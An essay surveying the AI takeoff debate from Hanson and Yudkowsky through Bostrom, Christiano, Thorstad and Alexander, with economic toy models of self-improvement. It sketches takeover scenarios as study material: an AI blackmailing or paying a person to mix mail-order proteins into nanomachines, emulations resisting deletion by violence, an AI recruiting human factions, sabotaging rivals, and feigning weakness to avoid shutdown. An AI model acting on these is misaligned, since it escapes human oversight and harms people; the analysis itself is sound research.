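Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist to fund a set of tools that can all help improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the best versions to itself and go on improving them until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

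The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. His team built a working system and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart thus had a long head start in one of the century's most powerful technologies and a plan for using tools to make better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have saved them, because most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and those usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

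Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved the wrong thing. A word processor might make a writer 20 per cent faster overall but help only 2 per cent with the hard part, which is having good ideas. The next generation of tools depends on better ideas, so the feedback is weak. He also calculated that if a group produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent boost to its own work speeds up its total progress by 0.5 per cent. To take off locally, a project would have to bring as much as possible of the work that drives progress in-house.

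This reply concedes a good deal to Hanson by accepting that a project relying on the world's research and hardware cannot pull far ahead of the world. The remaining dispute is over how much of that outside work an AI could take over. It seems fairly plausible that a very capable AI could do the work of programmers, but replacing chip manufacturers and power companies would be much harder because their work needs buildings and equipment.

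Hanson's other test case was cities, which he discussed in "Is the City-ularity Near?". Land in a great city is valuable largely because of the people and firms nearby. A city that discovered a much better way to organise itself could therefore attract newcomers, who would make it more attractive still. Yet no city has absorbed the world economy, and Hanson did not expect one to do so suddenly. The comparison illustrates that strong local feedback is familiar and rarely leads to domination. But a city fills up, and its residents can leave with what they have learned. An AI that ran on its own hardware and kept its discoveries secret would not face quite the same limits.

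In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when early wins make later wins easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when legal barriers stop competitors from sharing information. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards or need one another's products, and when antitrust law stops anyone from winning too much. Hanson thought the first farmers and industrialists gained less over their rivals than the earliest forms of life had, mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

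Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He also said that an AI which took over poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. Several items on the list both men accepted, such as patents, publication habits and antitrust enforcement, are things societies choose. But Yudkowsky thought the feedback inside a self-improving AI would be strong enough to outweigh them.

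Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in particular about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected this to be difficult because two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. AI projects at the time also used very different designs, so an improvement to one program would not fit another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have with cars and most other technologies, making it easier to trade ideas and components. A project that can buy most of its improvements from others, and sell its own, has less reason to work alone.

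### A monthly doubling is not slow

Hanson expected AI to bring rapid change, with machine intelligence cutting the doubling time of the world economy from about fifteen years to a few weeks or months. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. But he disputed that one project would do this by itself while everyone else made no progress.

Hanson reached the figure by looking at earlier changes in growth. In his rough reconstruction, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived as hunter-gatherers, about every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and about every fifteen years after the industrial revolution. Farming sped up growth roughly 250-fold, and industry roughly 67-fold. Another speedup between these two sizes would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and a little under three months. Hanson meant this as an estimate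 for the next great change, whatever caused it, though he thought machine intelligence the most likely cause.

The calculation uses only two ratios, and the older figures are very uncertain, so it is a loose guide at best. It does show that even economic history can be used to forecast astonishingly fast growth. Yudkowsky objected to the calculation because it doesn't explain what caused each change. He thought an AI able to rewrite itself would not be limited to monthly doublings or need to cooperate with a large society of equals.

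Growth this fast might leave humans without control even in a spread-out takeoff. The economy would double twelve times between a parliament's annual budgets. Markets and contracts might still govern what happens, but AIs could be doing most of the work and making most of the decisions.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, examined this problem for whole-brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer copies of particular human brains. Hanson thought ems were slightly more likely than hand-programmed AI to arrive first. In his scenario, owners could copy an em freely, until competition drove wages down to the cost of running it. Humans who owned capital would do well. Shulman asked what would happen when a better em appeared and the owners of a data centre wanted to delete millions of copies that could no longer pay their rent. The copies might use politics or violence to survive,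 and if they were numerous and capable enough, legal ownership might give the humans little protection. Owners could avoid this only if they had a reliable way to make ems obey. But he argued that one owner could then use an obedient population of ems to take over the world.

Shulman's dilemma is a strong objection to assuming that human property rights would survive automatically, but it does not show that they would fail. People could limit the copying of ems or give them rights that made rebellion less attractive. They would have to do this before the ems became too powerful, so here too early human decisions could shape a later economy that humans no longer run.

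### From software to physical power

Even an extremely intelligent program needs some way to act on the world. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could get one quickly because it would think much faster than people. He calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. A week of ordinary time would feel like more than 19,000 years, so the AI would have a strong incentive to find faster ways to act on the physical world.

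Yudkowsky imagined a route through mail-order proteins. In the 2008 version, the AI must also persuade, pay or blackmail at least one person into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, perhaps one that responds to sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and the AI uses it to build better machines until it has full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the whole process might take about a week from when the AI could solve the protein problem. He presented it as one route among many, since a mind with that much time to think would probably find a better one.

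A faster mind would make better use of its time, but it would not make a chemical reaction finish or a courier arrive any sooner, and failed experiments would still have to be repeated. The one-week timeline also assumes that the AI can predict how its machines will behave almost entirely in advance. If it needed fifty rounds of testing, with a three-day wait at the laboratory each time, the waiting alone would take 150 days. That is still very fast, but it would give other people many more chances to notice.

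In "Total Nano Domination" (November 2008), Yudkowsky examined the manufacturing question without assuming a superintelligent AI, asking whether one group of humans with nanotechnology could outpace the rest of the world. Computers had improved rapidly for decades without any country gaining a permanent lead, partly because everyone who built software had to buy hardware and electricity from others. A group with a molecular factory that could make solar cells and copies of itself from ordinary matter would largely escape this dependence. If a hundred groups were racing, the winner might need only a week's lead to spread its machines around the world.

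Yudkowsky then raised objections to his own story. A country with self-copying machines would still have to design weapons and a way to govern people. Self-replication could also arrive gradually, since a factory might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need to buy an expensive chip. By the time one country's machines could do without outside parts, other countries would probably have machines nearly as good, as well as nuclear weapons. He was still not reassured, because he could not predict how governments or capital markets would react if they learned that a rival was a year away from the technology.

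The missing 1 per cent could matter more than the rest. Suppose the factory can make everything except one chip, and the chip's supplier sells a thousand a month. The owner can add at most a thousand factories a month, however quickly the factory makes the other parts. The supplier can also raise the price, ask questions or stop selling.

By December, as he worked up to the post "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky was forecasting an AI that could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades, "probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology". Hanson replied in "Whither Manufacturing?" that people read too much into such phrases, picturing a fridge-sized machine that makes anything cheaply at home. In practice, he argued, production moves closer to or further from customers depending on costs, and no general law makes it ever more local. A large plant can often produce more cheaply,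 while a small one saves on transport and can adapt to local demand. Nanotechnology might well change those costs without making every owner self-sufficient.

Hanson's argument is a good one about what ordinary buyers would choose. But an AI that feared being switched off might make things itself even when buying them would be cheaper, as countries sometimes do with weapons. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that technology naturally leads to self-sufficiency than against the idea that a determined AI could pursue it. Producing things less efficiently would still slow the AI down.

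The indifference claim becomes weaker if an AI needs people's labour, supplies or consent to gain physical power. A single technician who mixes vials is easy to deceive, but a building site with 2,000 workers is difficult to hide, and the workers can stop work. Suppliers' delivery times would limit the AI's growth, and their refusal could end it. The AI might also need consent, such as planning permission, a licence or access to the electricity grid. With enough money, it could probably obtain much of this openly, from people who were glad of the business. The AI's dependence gives people a chance to influence it, but they have to notice that chance and be willing to use it.

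### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had concluded that both sides needed a clearer account of growth. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI does mental work, uses the results to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and can then do more mental work. The return is how much extra ability it gains from what it puts in. The paper also quotes a version of this idea from Chalmers, who asked whether a given increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

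The fizzle, in which each round adds less than the last, was one of three scenarios. Yudkowsky called another "intelligence combustion", where each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement, as he thought happened in the world economy. AIs would at first do a small part of the world's mental work, then more as they became cheaper, and growth would speed up gradually. No single AI could match the contributions of billions of people, so most progress in AI would still come from the wider economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

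In the third scenario, the explosion, each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to much more than one further improvement, and the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky's main evidence was again human evolution. As far as he could tell, natural selection had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison incredibly oversimplified and gave a longer version, but even that covers only one evolutionary line and a process unlike engineering. It is evidence against the view that intelligence must always become exponentially harder to improve, but much weaker evidence about how fast an AI would improve.

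Strong returns would not guarantee a local takeoff. Yudkowsky asked why the richest country doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia because it could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements could not pass between the species. An AI's improvements might spread as technology does between countries, but he thought secrecy and incompatible designs could keep them local, like genes within a species.

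Whether a project could take off alone depends on how much of the progress happens inside it. Suppose that across the whole economy, each improvement in AI leads to 1.5 further improvements, so that progress explodes. If only 40 per cent of those happen inside the leading project, each improvement leads to just 0.6 more there, and the project's progress would die out if it were cut off from everyone else. To take off alone, it would need to produce more than two-thirds of the further improvements itself. An AI that could replace thousands of outside researchers might reach that level, so the calculation does not rule out a local takeoff, but evidence of rapid progress in the field as a whole cannot establish one.

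Both men's favourite comparisons fit this framework. Engelbart's team did a tiny share of the work its progress depended on, while the human line had to do all of its own evolving. The two men disagree about which of these an advanced AI project would resemble, and the answer could change as the AI took over more kinds of work.

### How their side predictions turned out

During the debate, the two men made many predictions about how AI would develop before any takeoff. About fifteen years later, when GPT-4 was new, the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed some 700 pages of the debate to see whose predictions had held up better. For each topic, it compared how surprised each man would have been by what had happened since.

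Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on two of the clearer cases. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project in which people enter a huge number of facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Modern AI does not use it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, but this counts for less because both men were very unsure about dates.

Hanson does better on several questions that bear directly on whether progress is local. AI designs did converge, largely on one type of neural network called the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Researchers also reuse parts of one trained network in another. Computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky had suggested. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. After 2012, researchers got much of their progress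 by running neural networks on far more powerful hardware. The retrospective gives Hanson a slightly better record overall, on a small sample.

Readers disputed some of the scoring. One commenter said that language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output, and that developers mostly trained new systems from scratch. If so, Yudkowsky had been right about whether AIs would share what they learn. Another commenter thought the evidence clearly favoured Yudkowsky on how general AI designs would be and how soon powerful AI would come, but favoured Hanson on the need for computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

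Other questions depend on what the two men meant. Yudkowsky claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Language models seem to support Hanson's argument that AI would need accumulated human knowledge, since their developers train them on a large share of everything that people have written. But an AI that first learns from human writing may not go on needing people to write more, so it is unclear how much this helps Hanson on the main question.

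The greater problem with scoring these predictions is that they concern a period in which humans did most of the research. Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens after an AI can do that research itself and improve how it does it. Ideas spread easily between companies while researchers publish papers and change jobs, but they might spread much less once AIs inside one company's data centre do the work. Hanson's better record is a reason to trust economic reasoning about the period before that change. It is weaker evidence about what comes after, because Yudkowsky had always said that the process would be different then.

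The need for computing power matters more because it bears on one of the conditions for the indifference claim. An AI in a basement that had to grow a thousandfold would need to buy, rent or steal a lot of hardware, and each of these takes time and can attract attention. But a company that owns an enormous data centre has already bought the hardware. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he could not rule out an AI whose developers used huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. Such an AI might be able to improve its software for some time before it needed anything more from suppliers, though its owners would know where it was and could still turn off the power.

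## 2014 to 2022: decisive advantage, gradual takeoff and economies of AIs

By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking how much more capable an AI would become by putting its own work back into improving itself. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question and connected it to whether the first project to build such an AI could dominate all the others.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says a takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has modern tools and information. It ends at "strong superintelligence", far beyond the combined abilities of everyone alive. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

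In a slow takeoff, states could negotiate treaties, universities could train new experts, and groups losing out could organise. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. In a fast one, people might manage a simple action they had already planned, which Bostrom compared to opening the case that holds a president's nuclear codes. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he admitted that such a rapid change had no precedent "outside myth and religion".

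### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. The effort comes from the AI itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes.

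Society affects both terms of the equation. Investors who see a promising result can pay for more researchers and computers, which raises optimisation power. Laws can raise recalcitrance, as in Bostrom's example of rules against copying brain emulations or experimenting on them, though competition might later eliminate such rules. The equation alone therefore does not support the indifference claim, which depends on the values of the two terms.

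Bostrom works through a case in which outsiders put in a constant amount of effort and the AI doubles in capability every 18 months. This requires recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, to halve with each doubling. At the crossover, when the AI's own effort matches everyone else's, total effort has doubled and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18, although in reality physical limits would prevent this.

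If everyone outside the AI stopped working on it at the crossover, the same equations would reach infinity after about 26 months, only eight months later than if they had continued. In this model, human effort hardly matters once the AI does half the work. But the result assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling whatever people do. If it stayed at its crossover level, a thousandfold gain would take more than thirteen years, even with everyone still helping.

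Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. For example, the project could buy many more computers, or the AI could read the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) found these arguments weak. She expected developers to have already used any cheap hardware and readable text on the way to human level. She was right about text, since developers have already trained language models on vast amounts of it.

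Grace also doubted that a project would easily reach the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. To get strong feedback, Google would have to provide nearly everything its own staff rely on, and an AI that replaced the staff would come much closer to doing that.

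She also tested the assumption about investment on renewable energy, a case she chose before looking at the figures. Funding rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of progress she found hardly responded. One technology is weak evidence, but it counts against assuming that a rush of money into AI would speed up progress proportionally.

### A six-month head start

In Bostrom's terms, a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a head start becomes a decisive advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

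Suppose Company A's AI reaches human level on 1 January, six months before Company B's. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, A has a superintelligence by mid-January, while B's takeoff does not begin until July. For five and a half months, no other system comes close to A's. If A's system can sabotage B's research, B never catches up. Courts and governments have had only the two weeks of A's takeoff to react, and they may not have noticed it.

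Now suppose the takeoff lasts five years and capability doubles every six months, for a thousandfold gain. A's system is always twice as capable as B's. That is a valuable lead, but B can hire A's engineers, copy its methods or join forces with a third company. A legislature has time to tax A or break it up.

Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, to see which lead times are realistic. The gap between the leading superpower and its rival ranged from about one month to sixty months. He concluded that two projects would hardly ever go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would probably go through a slow takeoff at the same time, and that either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

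A lead shorter than the whole takeoff can still be decisive if it covers the final, fastest stretch. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that trade, stolen technology and coalitions of rivals may fail to keep a frontrunner in check, because a leading project might keep its innovations to itself and lengthen its lead.

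In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used rough numbers to assess whether one project could dominate the world. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it. Another participant objected that the project would not need half the world economy if it could control the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

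The same discussion turned to Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. One participant pointed out that local rebels had joined the invaders in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find allies in the same way. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. Human politics would then matter a great deal to how the AI won, even if people had no say afterwards.

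### Hanson's objection to one runaway project

Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014 and still could not see how one project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, could become better at innovation than everyone else combined. Everyone else is already trying to innovate. If better software makes software easier to write, it should do so outside the project as well. A project that hides its discoveries stops others from building on them, but it also gives up the income from selling them.

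He saw intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of well-made parts, rather than as a single thing that one team could improve. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an "industry" and waving it about in the town square, but industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

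In the second reading-group post, Grace argued that before Bostrom's crossover, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world should be improving about as fast. If so, the project has to pull ahead after the crossover, and its lead until then depends on ordinary things such as secrecy, talent and money.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quoted a passage from Hanson's book of that year. The passage compares the local explosion to a comic-book plot about a genius villain and lists fifteen reasons to doubt it. Several of these concern research. Hanson argued that sixty years of AI work suggested that a system's overall design matters only modestly, and that better algorithms tend to follow better hardware. He added that most economic progress does not come from basic research, nor most research progress from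 a few geniuses. A reader complained that some of the citations were too weak to support Hanson's confident wording, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Hanson's argument against a local takeoff is strongest when the project is a small team with one brilliant idea. It is weaker when the project is a company that already controls a noticeable share of the world's computing power, because that company has less far to go. But a project of that size also depends on more outsiders, so more people have a way to interfere with a takeoff.

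J. Storrs Hall, commenting on the same passage, agreed that a local explosion was unlikely and described feedback through society instead. Once people saw that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured in, the aeroplanes improved, and the improvements attracted more money. He thought something similar was happening to AI in 2016. This kind of growth can be very fast, but it depends on investors staying enthusiastic.

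### Culture and services

Hanson's list includes the claim that humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based an argument on this idea in 2017. He held that most human intelligence lies outside the individual brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A person who grew up without any of these would achieve little, however good their brain was. He argued that civilisation has improved itself over many generations, but no single brain has ever done so. He therefore expected that a machine with a better "brain" would have to progress along with the civilisation around it.

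This is a good reason not to treat an AI as an isolated mind that can work out anything by thinking. But an AI can absorb much of that culture by reading, and Bostrom pointed out that a billion copies of one program could pool what they had learned every hour, which no human society can do. Thorstad, a later critic of Bostrom, partly answers this by pointing out that humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress, and that this has taken it only so far. Even so, Chollet showed only that an advanced mind needs a society around it, and a billion communicating copies might be enough of one.

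Eric Drexler, whose work had shaped Yudkowsky's views on nanotechnology, questioned in 2019 whether there would be a single self-improving agent. He expected companies to develop many AI services, each for a limited kind of task, such as translating text, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some would help to build better services. AI research could then become almost fully automatic, and very fast, without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing its own long-term plans.

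In Drexler's account, an industry carries out recursive self-improvement. People decide which services to commission, buy and combine, so prices, contracts and safety standards all affect what comes next. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu fits this account fairly well, because humans still checked the results of nearly all the systems it covered. But Drexler's account also allows for customers joining many services into something that acts like an agent, and competition will push firms to do so if managing the separate parts is slow and expensive. Whether AI stays divided into services therefore depends partly on commercial decisions by people who may not be thinking about control.

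### Four years before one

Christiano became the main defender of a gradual takeoff in 2018. He made the testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the current doubling time as about 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's "gradual" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

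His main reason is that people who can build something remarkable could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and the worse version would already have been useful. An AI that can do all AI research should therefore follow one that does most of it, which should follow one that does some. Each would earn money and speed up the economy before its successor appeared.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2021. Yudkowsky thought the smooth lines on Christiano's graphs might not correspond to anything people would notice. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms the world. The growth rate is the same, but governments and investors respond to effects they can see, so steady growth could still take them by surprise.

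Yudkowsky also expected laws to hide progress. Regulators can delay self-driving cars for years, and he seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy one. A dangerous AI in a laboratory would not need anyone's approval. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also pretend to be less capable than it was. On this view, institutions could delay useful products without slowing the research behind them. The takeoff would then look more sudden, because those products would not have raised output and alarmed the public beforehand.

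Yudkowsky again cited the sudden rise of humans as a precedent, this time comparing them with chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so large improvements in that ability were still available. He expected AI companies, which do try to make their systems useful, to make such improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the curve of progress but did not think it would necessarily make it smooth. Christiano's reply seems fairly strong for abilities that companies know to aim for, but they cannot aim for one that nobody has thought to measure.

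Christiano said that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the interval might be a month, or even an hour. He again used the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 is hugely different from one of 1.001.

That difference is real, but it takes time to appear, because crossing the threshold determines whether growth continues, not how quickly. At 1.001 a reaction needs nearly 700 generations to double. A reactor can get through 700 generations in a moment, whereas an AI project that needed a week for each round of improvement would take more than thirteen years.

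Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for the near future were hard to tell apart. As Alexander puts it, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died. They disagreed somewhat about sudden advances like the Go program AlphaGo. Christiano thought these happened in fields where few people were investing, and he expected fewer of them once AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. A few months later they found something to bet on, because Yudkowsky thought an AI was a little more likely to win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025 than Christiano did. The bet tests who is better at predicting AI progress in mathematics, but it has little bearing on what happens after AI takes over AI research.

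When Alexander wrote his account, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's four-year test a 69 per cent chance of being met, about four points lower than before the debate. Readers in a small survey also moved towards Yudkowsky's view. These results reflect how persuasive the two men were to people already interested in the subject.

A gradual takeoff would give society many more ways to influence the outcome. People would see that something extraordinary was happening while AIs were still weak enough to test and correct. Customers could refuse to buy unsafe products, insurers could charge more to cover them, and governments could introduce and revise rules. But Alexander notes that there would also be no single point of control. The outcome would depend on the usual competition between companies and states, any of which might fear falling behind if it slowed down. In a fast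 takeoff, by contrast, one careful team could in principle get everything right without having to persuade a legislature.

A gradual takeoff may still not give people enough time to respond. Four years is about one term of a parliament, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* later warned that the world would have to make major decisions much faster than its institutions were designed to. Raemon, a reader whom Alexander quotes, thought the gradual scenario might be more frightening because the situation would keep changing while people were trying to carry out their plans. Christiano's test can also be met while most people lose what influence they had, since it only requires world output to double in four years before it doubles in one.

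### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected growth to become extremely fast, which the philosopher David Thorstad disputes. His working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) argues against the claim that self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion. He called the growth assumptions behind that claim "implausible" in the working paper and "undersupported" in the published version (Thorstad 2024).

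Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, partly because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model of world population, based on the accelerating growth of the time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. An intelligence explosion would have to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, and examples from the early, easy stage of a technology cannot show that it would.

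He expects good ideas to become harder to find as more of them are found. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by greatly increasing research spending, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. This undermines Bostrom's 18-month example, which treats the outside effort as roughly constant.

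With the same starting values from Bostrom, a thousandfold gain in intelligence takes more than 2,000 years if recalcitrance doubles each time the AI's intelligence doubles.

Thorstad adds that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a task without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the task gets at most ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations take time to build, and physical laws limit how small a transistor can be. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power, since exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding.

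The point about ratings is weaker than it looks, because whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence. Chess and Go players use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A steady gain in points therefore repeatedly multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The best reply to Thorstad is that falling research productivity shows how much more work each step needs, but not how quickly that work could be done. Bostrom had already noted that a takeoff can be fast even while recalcitrance rises, if optimisation power rises fast enough. The chip industry relied on human researchers, who did not think faster each year or copy themselves. Yudkowsky had relied on the same point in the argument about Moore's law that Hanson criticised in 1998. If all the work in the 2,000-year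 example went a thousand times faster, it would take about two years.

This reply works for thinking and programming, but much less well for bottlenecks such as building chip factories. The two parts of Thorstad's case also matter differently for society. The growing difficulty of finding ideas only gives people more time, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone cooperates with the AI, but a shortage of chips or electricity gives their suppliers something to bargain with.

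An AI also does not need to be thousands of times more intelligent than humans to escape their control. Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe do not depend on an intelligence explosion. He replies that anyone making those arguments must show in detail how a less powerful AI could do so much damage when rivals would have time to compete with it and people time to respond.

### An economy without people

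Most of these critics expect markets, suppliers or competitors to remain important, but these could remain important even if people did not. Alexander had described how this could happen in his essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he called speculative and loosely credited to the philosopher Nick Land.

He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, and its chief executive would like a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each change increases profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the company, which now sells batteries only for lorries that carry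 raw materials between other automated firms.

If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would build mines, roads and factories for one another. The economy might grow very quickly. Prices would still guide investment, shortages would still hold up production, and a firm that ignored its costs would still fail. Economists could explain much of what happened, but very little of it could be explained by what people wanted. On the explanatory reading, the indifference claim would be wrong about economics and right about human psychology, while on the causal reading it might be entirely right.

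Alexander was not sure that an economy of AIs could cut itself off completely from humans. He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without a human customer. But the first companies have to sell to humans, later ones sell to those companies, and humans own the original shares. Nobody has an obvious reason to pay for a closed loop, so he thought one would form only by accident. One of his readers added that the economy can change only as fast as people put AIs in charge of things, which gives people a chance to choose differently.

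The accident need not be dramatic, however. Alexander pictured a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, each serving the next slightly imperfectly. If every layer kept 99 per cent of the purpose it received, about 37 per cent would remain after all hundred. The figures are illustrative, but they show how an economy could drift away from human wants without anyone deciding that it should.

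Regulation might not be enough to control automated companies. Alexander gave the example of a ride-hailing program that takes payment in digital currency and pays strangers to run it on their computers. A government could arrest the programmer and still not stop the service unless it went after every driver and passenger. If automated companies became more intelligent than their regulators, they could also find loopholes faster than people could close them. Controlling companies would then change from a political problem into a technical one, which is how to give AIs the right goals.

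Alexander did not expect any of this, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around AIs. The scenario fits better with the slower, more widespread growth that Hanson and Christiano expected. People might then still own most of the shares, which could give them a great deal of influence, but only while courts enforced their claims and the companies obeyed the courts. Writers in 2025 discussed this slow loss of influence under the name "gradual disempowerment".

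## 2023 to 2026: economic models of what sets the pace

In Alexander's automated economy, prices and shortages still matter long after people no longer do. The economists who studied recursive self-improvement in the 2020s concentrated on the shortages. A self-improving AI needs computing power, capital, data and permission, and so far society supplies all of them. If the supply of one stays fixed as the AI improves, the AI may be able to compensate with more or better thinking. In that case, the people who control that input can change when an intelligence explosion happens but not much else. Otherwise, they decide whether it happens at all.

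### A toy model

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Ord gives it in nearly this form:

*dA/dt = k·R^λ·A^(1−β)*

A is the quality of the AI's software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. It starts at 1 and rises at the rate dA/dt. R is research effort, and k sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If it is below 1, doubling the effort brings less than that, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once the software is four times better, the same effort brings half the percentage gain it did at the start.

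All the numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

Suppose AIs do all the research. Their effort depends on their computing power, C, and on how good their software is, so R = A·C. Better software then has the same effect as hiring more researchers. If λ is greater than β, this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and A runs away to infinity at time

*T = 1/[(λ−β)·k·C^λ]*

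With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and k·C = 0.5 per year, T is 4 years. The value of A reaches 4 after two years, 16 after three, and 1,600 about five weeks before the four years are up.

Suppose a government halves C with a tax or a limit on chip sales. T rises from 4 years to 8. The explosion still comes, which is roughly the indifference claim, but four extra years would matter a great deal to anyone testing whether the AI was safe. Halving C doubles the time left, so acting at the start gains four years, while waiting until the end of the third year gains only one.

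The result is very different if research also needs experiments that only computing power can provide. In the strictest case, extra AI researchers add nothing because they all have to wait for the same machines. Then R = C, and A only quadruples in those 4 years. The table compares the three cases.

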